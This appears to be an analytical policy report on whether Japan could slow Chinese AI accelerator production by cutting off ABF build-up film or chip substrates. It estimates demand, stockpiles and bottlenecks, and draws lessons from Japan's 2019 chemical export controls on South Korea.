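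Zhongtai's forecasts imply world film demand of about 24 million m² in 2026. China's AI accelerators would need 1.7% of that in the middle case, with a range of 0.6% to 5%. Ajinomoto does not appear to publish its output in square metres, but its 96% market share would put it at about 23 million m², so the percentages would be almost the same if measured against Ajinomoto's output alone.

Mainland plants use about 14% of the world's film, or 3.4 million m² a year. Accelerators would take 12% of that in the middle case and 35% in the high case. If the reported 30% cut applied to all of this film, 2.4 million m² would remain, twice what accelerators would need in the high case. But not all of that film is suitable for AI boards, and substrate makers have other customers to supply.

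Leading Interconnect's production is a check on these totals. The company laminated both sides of a panel about 727,000 times in 2025, which takes 386,000 m² of film if its panels are also 515 mm square. Applying its 12.6% share of the mainland market to Zhongtai's and QYResearch's figures for that year gives 325,000 m². The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the totals are about right.

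Plant capacity is a tighter constraint than film supply. In the middle case, two million good boards require 83,000 panels and 750,000 rounds of build-up. Leading Interconnect had machines for about 1.2 million rounds a year in early 2026, so accelerators would take more than 60% of its capacity. In the high case, they would need 2.2 million rounds, nearly twice its installed capacity. One of its Shenzhen plants could handle all 2.2 million once fully equipped.

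Mainland-owned plants would have much more trouble. The middle case needs about 6,900 panels a month, ten times what Fastprint's Guangzhou subsidiary was selling in early 2026, judging by its revenue. Shennan has more experience with FC-BGA boards but does not publish how many it makes.

### Could China stockpile film or substrates?

Space and money would not be obstacles to stockpiling the film. A 30 μm film is 84 μm thick with its two plastic liners, so the 400,000 m² needed for a year's supply for every accelerator in the middle case would take up about 34 m³. Even with the wasted space around rolls, that should fit in one 40-foot refrigerated container. Leading Interconnect spent RMB 108.7 million on ABF in 2025, or about RMB 280 per square metre if it used all it bought. At that price, the year's supply would cost about RMB 110 million.

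Age is the main limit on storing film, because the resin keeps reacting and old film may flow too little during lamination. Suppliers typically guarantee comparable epoxy films for six to twelve months in a freezer, though the period for ABF depends on the grade. Cooling a typical epoxy from 5°C to −20°C slows the reaction about 20-fold. However, very cold film can crack, and moisture condenses on it if a worker opens the package before it warms up.

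A plant that always uses its oldest rolls first can keep a permanent stock, but the stock can't cover a period longer than the film's shelf life. Such a stock could still be useful if the plants gave accelerators priority. In the middle case, six weeks' supply of film for all mainland plants is enough for a year of accelerators, provided it is the right grade and keeps for a year.

Leading Interconnect does not seem to have been stockpiling film before the reported cut. It spent RMB 186 on ABF per round of build-up in 2024, RMB 149 in 2025 and RMB 121 in the first quarter of 2026. Stockpiling would normally raise that figure, although a shift to cheaper grades could offset the increase. Buying extra film has presumably been harder since August.

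Finished substrates are better to store than film. The film in them has already hardened, so it no longer has to stay cold. The main risks are moisture and oxidation of the contacts, which sealed packs and another bake before assembly can control. At Leading Interconnect's prices, a nine-round substrate would cost about RMB 500 (US$70), less than 0.5% of the roughly US$20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT.

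However, each board fits only one package design. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die but different memory, so they probably need different boards. Huawei also plans a new generation almost every year, and a stock of Ascend 950 boards would be of little use for the 960. A designer can therefore protect a chip already in production much more easily than the next one.

Huawei has stockpiled other parts on a large scale. Chinese companies collected about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. There is no public evidence of a similar stock of substrates.

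### Could designers use less?

A designer could use less film by removing layers. Going from nine build-up rounds to seven takes 22% less film per board started, or about 25% less per good board if each round ruins 2% of boards. But the board loses four copper layers, which can weaken its power supply. If a chip draws 600 W at 0.8 V, or 750 A, through a board with a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm, the board wastes 28 W and the voltage drops by 38 mV. With a quarter less copper for power, the board wastes 38 W and the voltage drops by 50 mV, so the chip may have to run more slowly to stay stable.

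Smaller packages save film mainly by improving yield. If half of 100 mm boards fail because of random defects, only about 16% of 50 mm boards would. Four small boards would then need about 40% less film than one large one. Huawei has already shrunk its dies, from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was silicon yield.

Splitting one package into four slows communication because more data has to travel over the links between chips. The 950DT reads its own memory at 4 TB/s but sends data to other chips at only about 1 TB/s. The system also needs more switches, optical parts and electricity. Huawei already connects 384 chips in one system to make up for weaker processors, so it has experience with this trade-off.

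Lower-grade film mostly affects the links that leave the package. Over 5 cm of wiring, a signal loses about as much of its power at 112 Gb/s with the older GX-92 grade of ABF as it does at 224 Gb/s with the low-loss GZ-41 grade. A designer forced to use the older film might therefore need to halve the speed of each link. To send 1 TB/s, the chip would then need 72 pairs of wires in each direction instead of 36, and the extra wires might require the layers the designer was trying to save.

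HBM traffic runs through the interposer, so it needs no data wiring in the substrate. Epoch AI, judging by a purported photo of Huawei's 950PR, says the chip's memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM, so its wiring probably runs through the substrate. Carrying the memory's 1.6 TB/s would take about 1,500 data wires at 8.5 Gb/s each, an ordinary speed for phone memory. These slower signals can tolerate an older film, but the wires take up a lot of room. Avoiding HBM, which is in short supply, may therefore increase Huawei's need for substrates.

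### Which input runs out first?

A finished accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the output:

packages = the smallest of (memory ÷ memory per package), (good dies ÷ dies per package) and (good substrates)

Suppose a company has enough HBM for 750,000 packages and enough substrates for two million. If it loses half the substrates, it still has a million, and output stays at 750,000. Output falls only if it loses more than 62.5% of the substrates. A smaller loss reduces the surplus, although it may also raise substrate prices. Extra substrates wouldn't raise output either.

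The next table applies this to 2026. The last three rows show how much accelerator production each input could support if accelerators had first claim on it, using the middle case for boards.

| Input | Packages it could support |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's share | 0.24 million |
| All of Huawei's HBM, including stockpiled and smuggled | 0.75 million |
| Leading Interconnect's installed lines | 3.2 million |
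| 20,000 advanced wafers a month | 5 million |
| Film for mainland plants after a 30% cut | 12 million |

HBM is by far the scarcest input, and Huawei's behaviour supports this. In early December it asked prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026). In September it cut the planned size of its Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. An expert quoted in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) blamed the cut on limited production capacity and HBM supply.

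The wafer figure is less certain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* conservatively puts the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and says Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of them. A wafer fits about 143 dies of 400 mm². If 30% work, 20,000 wafers a month are enough for five million two-die packages a year. SMIC's real yield may be lower, and its other customers want wafers too. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so SMIC can't respond quickly to new orders. Wafers could limit Cambricon, which has to compete with Huawei for them, as much as memory does.

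Substrates could be the first limit on output for chips that don't use HBM. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, and for that chip the limit could be ordinary memory, wafers or boards. Hygon's server CPUs don't need HBM either. This may be why *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported a scramble for substrate capacity among ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Hygon, packaging companies and Huawei's chip-design arm while HBM was still scarce.

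Wang's article also says ByteDance is preparing to spend RMB 100 billion a year on substrates by 2030. That figure is very unlikely to cover substrates alone, and may include the chips themselves. It is more than four times Frost & Sullivan's forecast for the whole mainland FC-BGA market that year, and would buy 200 million substrates at RMB 500 each. The reported scramble for substrates is more plausible, since Leading Interconnect's machines were already running at 93% utilization in early 2026.

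If Ascend boards are closer to the high case, Leading Interconnect's installed lines could make only 1.1 million a year, which is less than Huawei's estimated output. Huawei would then need other suppliers even if it had all of Leading Interconnect's capacity. HBM supply would still limit output of the chips that use HBM, but the 950PR could run short of boards.

The gap between memory and substrates should narrow by 2028. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT's HBM production more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei also plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both need larger substrates. If Ascend boards moved from the middle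 case to the high case, Huawei would need nearly three times as much film for the same number of chips.

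## Would a cut-off of substrates or films work as a lever?

A cut-off probably wouldn't work as a lever on its own over the next year or so. If Chinese plants used their film for AI accelerators first, Japan would have to withhold almost 90% of it before accelerators ran short. Other governments would also have to block finished substrates. A complete cut-off could do more damage from about 2028, but Chinese films may have qualified for AI boards by then. The closest precedent is Japan's 2019 controls on three chemicals sold to South Korea. They did no clear lasting harm to Korean chip production and pushed Korean buyers towards other suppliers.

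### Four ways to apply pressure

| Measure | Who must cooperate | When it would bite | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold film from mainland plants | Japan | When stocks run out, probably within a year | Imported boards, resold film, Chinese film |
| Withhold finished substrates from named chip designers | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Austria, the US | At the next order | Front companies, mainland-owned plants |
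| Withhold equipment and chemicals | Mainly Japan; also South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, the US | Months for chemicals, years for machines | Machines bought for ordinary circuit boards, Chinese suppliers |
| License film and check its end use | Japan, the substrate plants, Chinese authorities | Within weeks, through delays | False yield figures |

Japan could cut off build-up film by itself, since it makes almost 99% of the world's supply. But a ban on film for mainland plants would still let Chinese designers buy finished boards from Taiwan or South Korea. Two million accelerator boards at RMB 500 each would cost RMB 1 billion, about 2% of world FC-BGA sales. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies have already reserved much of the foreign capacity, as Wang reported, so Chinese designers would have to outbid other buyers. They could afford to, since paying three times the normal price would add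 about US$140 to a chip worth roughly US$20,000.

Smuggling could also weaken a cut-off. Chinese accelerators need about 400,000 m² of film a year in the middle case, and customers outside the mainland use about 20 million m², so it would be enough for 2% of their film to leak to China. A smuggler would have to keep the rolls cold, and Ajinomoto might notice a customer that ordered more film than its boards required. But each accelerator board uses only about US$8 worth of film, so a buyer could pay ten times the usual price without adding much to the chip's cost.

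**Finished substrates.** Substrates are easier to trace than film because each design fits one chip. A substrate maker should be able to identify the chip from the pattern of contacts, even if a packaging company places the order. This matters because packagers often serve both companies that a ban would target and companies that it wouldn't. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, cites a filing in which the Chinese packager Tongfu names Huawei's chip-design arm as an important customer. Tongfu also packages chips for AMD, so a ban on all substrates for Tongfu would hurt an American company too.

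A designer could still order through a front company that presents the chip as its own, or turn to plants in mainland China, where foreign governments have influence only over the foreign-owned ones. A film ban and a board ban work much better together, because either one alone leaves the other route open.

Leading Interconnect buys its exposure tools, laser drills, plating lines and laminators mainly from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China. A government can stop new deliveries quickly. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department sent letters that immediately barred three American toolmakers from supplying several plants of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). Most substrate machines are made outside the United States, so Washington would need Japan's help or a rule that covers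 foreign-made products.

Installed machines would keep running at least until they needed parts that only the maker can supply. Leading Interconnect expected to finish equipping its first Shenzhen plant by the end of 2026, and that plant alone could then make China's accelerator boards even in the high case. An equipment ban in 2027 would therefore come too late to limit production of current accelerators. It would matter more for the second Shenzhen plant, the four factories in Bao'an and the larger boards that designers will want by 2028.

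The ban would cost toolmakers little at the moment, because other customers would buy the machines that Chinese plants could not. AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026) describes a scramble for glass fibre and equipment from Japan, and reports that Unimicron's chairman, Sam Hsieh, says substrates and their upstream materials are critically short.

Enforcement would be harder because many of the same drills and exposure tools also make ordinary circuit boards, so a buyer can give a harmless reason for wanting one. Huawei has already used other companies to buy restricted equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that a network of chip plants linked to Huawei would spend US$7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, and called the network a scheme to evade sanctions.

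Chemicals and laminates would bite sooner because plants use them up. Four of Leading Interconnect's five largest suppliers in 2025 were Japanese, and together they provided a quarter of everything it bought:

| Material from Japanese suppliers | Purchases in 2025, RMB million |
|---|---|
| Copper-clad laminate and resin-soaked glass cloth | 227 |
| ABF | 109 |
| Solder-mask ink | 93 |

Some of this went into simpler boards, but the company spent more than twice as much on Japanese laminate and glass cloth as on ABF. Japan could therefore disrupt production without restricting film. But these materials have more alternative sources. Leading Interconnect bought RMB 43 million of laminate and glass cloth from a South Korean company in 2023. Leading Interconnect also gets some of its plating and other process chemicals from a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, which may give the US government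 some influence too.

Japan could **license film exports with end-use checks**, allowing film for plants that make boards for cars, PCs and foreign chipmakers but refusing it for listed AI-chip designers. In December 2024, the US restricted HBM exports to all of China but restricted some chipmaking equipment only for particular uses and users, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM before the controls began. They could stockpile much less film, because it degrades in storage.

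A cut-off would be hardest to enforce inside the plant. Rolls of film aren't marked for particular customers, and one panel line may make boards for a carmaker and an AI-chip designer on the same day. An inspector could compare the film a plant bought with the boards it sold, but that comparison depends on the plant's yield, which outsiders can't easily check.

Suppose a plant the size of Leading Interconnect's uses 386,000 m² of film a year and gets a 90% yield, but its operator reports 67% to inspectors. The operator could then hide about a quarter of the plant's good boards. Those boards would account for almost 100,000 m² of film, enough for more than 600,000 middle-case accelerator boards. Inspectors could limit how much is hidden by checking machine logs and scrap, but only if the Chinese authorities let them in.

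### The case for the lever

There appears to be no detailed public argument for withholding build-up film or substrates from China. The closest is a remark by Minoru Nogimori, an economist at the Japan Research Institute, who said in January that chip equipment and chemicals should be "important cards" for Japan. The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026), which quotes him, covers Japan's options in its dispute with China and focuses on photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits. Four Japanese companies had 72.5% of the photoresist market in 2021.

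American advocates of export controls have concentrated on chipmaking equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) argued to a House subcommittee for stronger controls on it. US policy aims to keep control of "chokepoint" technologies in the chip supply chain, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. Build-up film is more of a chokepoint than photoresist, since one company has nearly the whole market.

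An advocate of a cut-off could point to three features of film. A single government controls nearly all of the supply, so a cut-off would not require the long negotiations that slowed controls on chipmaking tools. Chinese substitutes for AI boards may not qualify until 2029. Film also ages, which limits how long a stockpile can last.

The second of these is weaker than it looks, because qualification takes years partly because customers already have good film and no reason to accept a worse one. If the alternative were no boards at all, they could accept much lower yields. If a Chinese film gave a yield of 30% instead of 67%, at the same cost per panel, a good board would cost about RMB 1,100 instead of RMB 500, which is still less than 1% of the chip's value. At that yield, China's accelerators would need about 185,000 panels a year, roughly half of what Leading Interconnect's first plant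 could process when fully equipped. Boards that pass the final test and then fail in a data centre would be a more serious problem, and extra panels would not solve it.

### Who else would pay?

Cutting off film would also hurt chipmakers outside the mainland. Judging by where AT&S and Leading Interconnect sell, up to RMB 2 billion of the RMB 7.7 billion of FC-BGA boards made in the mainland may go to customers outside it. RMB 2 billion is about 4% of what those customers buy, and substrates are already in short supply. Ajinomoto could send the film to Taiwan instead, but plants there are short of machines and could not quickly replace the lost boards. Japan could exempt orders from customers outside the mainland, but that would again raise the problem of tracing film inside the plant.

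Ajinomoto would lose about 14% of its film sales, or roughly ¥14 billion a year if its electronics business is nearly all ABF and mainland customers buy a typical mix of grades. In the current shortage, it would probably find other buyers. At the 31% annual growth that Zhongtai forecasts, demand outside the mainland would absorb the spare film in about seven months. A cut-off would hurt Ajinomoto much more in a slack market.

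The longer-term drawback is competition from Chinese film makers. They probably sell less than RMB 25 million of film a year at home. A full cut would leave them a market of about RMB 510 million, with no Japanese rival and customers who had to make their product work. He Hui of the research firm Omdia made this argument about photoresist, saying that a Japanese cut would only speed up China's move to self-sufficiency. The article with her comments, on BCCCI's website, also mentions South Korea as another source of photoresist, but South Korea would be much less help with film.

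Beijing already wants local film, and the reported supply cut in August gave plants a reason to test it. That doesn't fit the assumption behind this objection, that China would leave Ajinomoto's position alone without a ban. A ban would speed up a process already under way, but by how much is very uncertain, because money and orders can't solve every technical problem.

If Tokyo stopped Ajinomoto from selling film to China, Ajinomoto's other customers would probably also worry more about relying on one supplier. Diamond, a Japanese business publisher, describes an "anti-Ajinomoto alliance" starting to form among companies such as TSMC and Intel that already have this concern.

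Cooperation would be hard to sustain because much of the benefit would go to the United States, which wants to slow Chinese AI, while Japanese companies would bear most of the cost. The MIT Center for International Studies notes that allied firms remain deeply tied to Chinese markets and that mixed signals from Washington make the diplomacy harder, citing US officials' disagreement over whether Nvidia should keep selling its H20 chip to China. Japan might reasonably object to blocking sales of a US$8 sheet of resin while the United States debates selling China the whole accelerator.

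### How China could retaliate

China has threatened Japan over chip controls before. In 2024 senior Chinese officials warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, Fortune (2024) reported. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals it needs to make cars.

China has since carried out several measures of this kind, although for other reasons. Its relations with Japan broke down in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China banned dual-use exports to Japan the following January. According to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, China imposed most of its earlier mineral controls in response to trade measures, but openly tied this round to foreign policy.

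Some of the pressure falls on the chip industry itself. Main reported in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* that two large Japanese chemical companies were at risk of halting production of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas used to make AI chips. The gas's price had risen more than 200% in a year as Chinese controls on tungsten tightened supply.

The September deposits on dichlorosilane instead restrict what China buys. Chinese importers must deposit cash with customs worth up to 99.2% of the price, which can nearly double the money they need for each shipment. Chan and Yamaguchi report that the measure is provisional, pending an anti-dumping investigation, and covers Shin-Etsu Chemical among others. Japan is the leading producer of the purest grade, so the deposits also raise costs for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing seems willing to accept some of those costs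 to support its own suppliers.

Japan has less to lose from joining a cut-off than it had in 2024, because China has already imposed some of the penalties Japan feared. But China could still tighten those controls or extend them to more goods, so Japan would be risking far larger industries to restrict film sales worth only about US$70 million a year. Japan is the only US partner that matters for film, and Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* argues that China retaliates to discourage US partners from matching US controls.

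### What happened when Japan restricted chemicals in 2019

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly, but news reports linked the decision to a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. Exporters had to apply for a licence for each contract instead of using one licence for many shipments. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of the most trusted export destinations, according to the accounting firm EY (2019).

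The best study of the effects is Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024). They compared Japanese exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with exports of similar products and with exports to other countries. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with products or countries that the controls did not cover, to see how often an equally large effect would appear by chance.

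| | Hydrogen fluoride | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Etching and cleaning wafers | Printing circuit patterns | Flexible displays |
| Japan's share of Korean imports, January to May 2019 | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| Effect on Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 | −96.8% | No clear fall | No clear fall |
| Japan's share of Korean imports, 2022 | 7.7% | 77.4% | About 10 points below 2019 |

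The 2019 shares come from the logistics company DHL, and the 2022 shares come from Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. The sources sometimes define the chemicals differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For polyimide, Makioka and Zhang had to use a much wider customs category, in which Japan supplied only 21% of Korean imports.

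**Hydrogen fluoride** shipments from Japan to South Korea almost stopped. Japan approved the first one at the end of August, eight weeks after the controls began (Kim 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*). South Korea's total imports barely changed, because buyers turned to Taiwan and the United States, and ETNews also reported a large rise in imports from China. The Korean company Soulbrain had a process for mass-producing the high-purity chemical by January 2020. Samsung had begun using Korean-made hydrogen fluoride in part of its production by that September.

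Photoresist trade hardly fell, but this is weak evidence of what a real cut-off would do. The controls covered grades for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips. These grades made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. Japan brought back three-year licences for some photoresist in December 2019 (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Meanwhile, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold. Most of that rise came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests a switch to the advanced grades. Samsung's Belgian supplier was a joint venture part-owned by JSR, a Japanese company, so Samsung had avoided Japan's controls while still using Japanese know-how.

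Japan's restrictions had the least apparent effect on **fluorinated polyimide**. They covered only some grades, and Korean companies had already made good progress on producing their own, according to Asia Business Daily.

There is no clear sign that the controls reduced Korean chip output. Makioka and Zhang found a dip in semiconductor exports in late 2019, but demand for memory chips was falling worldwide at the time. Imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany also dropped sharply for one quarter, perhaps because companies delayed buying machines they might not have the chemicals to run.

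Japanese suppliers suffered. Stella Chemifa, which makes hydrogen fluoride, reported an 88% fall in quarterly operating profit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Makioka and Zhang followed four Japanese chemical makers whose combined sales at home fell about 15% between 2018 and 2021. Average sales at their South Korean subsidiaries were 56% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, because the companies had moved some of their business to South Korea, the country Japan was restricting. These sales figures are simple trends, which the pandemic may partly explain.

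Even so, Japan did not lose the whole market. By the third anniversary, Korean imports from Japan had begun to rise again and the effort to replace them had stalled, according to a Nikkei report cited in Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. Japan agreed to lift the controls in March 2023, but its share of Korea's photoresist imports still fell to 65.4% in 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025). The share dropped 12 points in two years, after dropping about 16 in the previous four. Buyers seem to have kept looking for alternatives after the threat had passed.

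### Would film follow the same pattern?

Build-up film would be harder to replace than any of the three chemicals. South Korea already bought more hydrogen fluoride from China than from Japan before the dispute, and it could get advanced photoresist from Belgium. Build-up film has no comparable source outside Japan. Soulbrain took about six months to announce a usable process, while Huazheng began work on its film in 2022 and was still at the small-batch stage in late 2026.

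Japan also never imposed a complete ban on Korea. It required exporters to apply for licences and granted many of them, whereas a government that wanted to slow Chinese AI would be much stricter. The precedent is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a film ban could do. It is better evidence of how customers and suppliers would behave afterwards, because the Korean companies had the same reasons to diversify that Chinese ones would have.

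China's restrictions on rare-earth exports suggest that diversification can be slow. After China imposed them in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and learned to use less. According to METI, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020. That 27-point drop took 11 years, while Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports fell by 28 points in six. Brookings notes that some of the heavier rare earths remain a problem, and China could use them against Japan again in 2026. A lever can keep working after it is used if the hardest part of the product stays hard to copy. For film, that part is probably the low-loss grades for large AI boards.

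### A full cut, a partial cut or a threat

| | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden full cut | Most mainland FC-BGA lines stop as film runs out; accelerators may continue on stocks | Chinese film makers have the whole home market; Japan keeps an advantage in the best grades at most |
| Cut of 30% | Simpler products lose film; accelerators are largely safe | Chinese film makers gain customers, with little effect on AI chips |
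| Threat held in reserve | No direct effect on output | Japan keeps its sales, but the threat weakens as Chinese films qualify |

A partial cut is the least useful of the three for slowing AI chips. Accelerators need about 12% of the film that mainland plants use, so they would run short only if the cut exceeded 88%, or about 65% in the high case. Both thresholds assume that plants give accelerators priority and have the right grade of film. A 30% cut would still leave a supply gap worth about RMB 150 million a year, at least six times what Chinese film makers probably sell at home now.

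A full cut-off at the start of 2027 would have a larger effect. Stocks of qualified film could last until early 2028 at best, and a Chinese film might qualify for AI boards between mid-2027 and mid-2029. China could therefore be without qualified film for between zero and about 18 months. At two million accelerators a year, an 18-month gap would mean three million fewer chips. That assumes China smuggles in no film, imports no boards and uses no film that hasn't qualified, so the real loss would probably be much smaller. The loss would be larger if stocks ran out sooner or Chinese films ran into new problems.

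HBM currently limits Chinese accelerators more than boards do. That gap should narrow by 2028, which would make a film ban more effective, but waiting would also give Huazheng and its rivals another year or two to improve their films.

A threat would avoid most of the downsides of a cut-off and might help in bargaining over rare earths, but the early evidence is discouraging. In December 2025 some Asian media reported that Japan was ready to restrict photoresist exports, according to The Star. China banned dual-use exports to Japan the next month anyway, and DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance* describes a faster push for local photoresist. Japan had not made a formal threat, so this is a poor test of whether one would work, but it suggests that talk of a cut-off is enough to make China look for substitutes.
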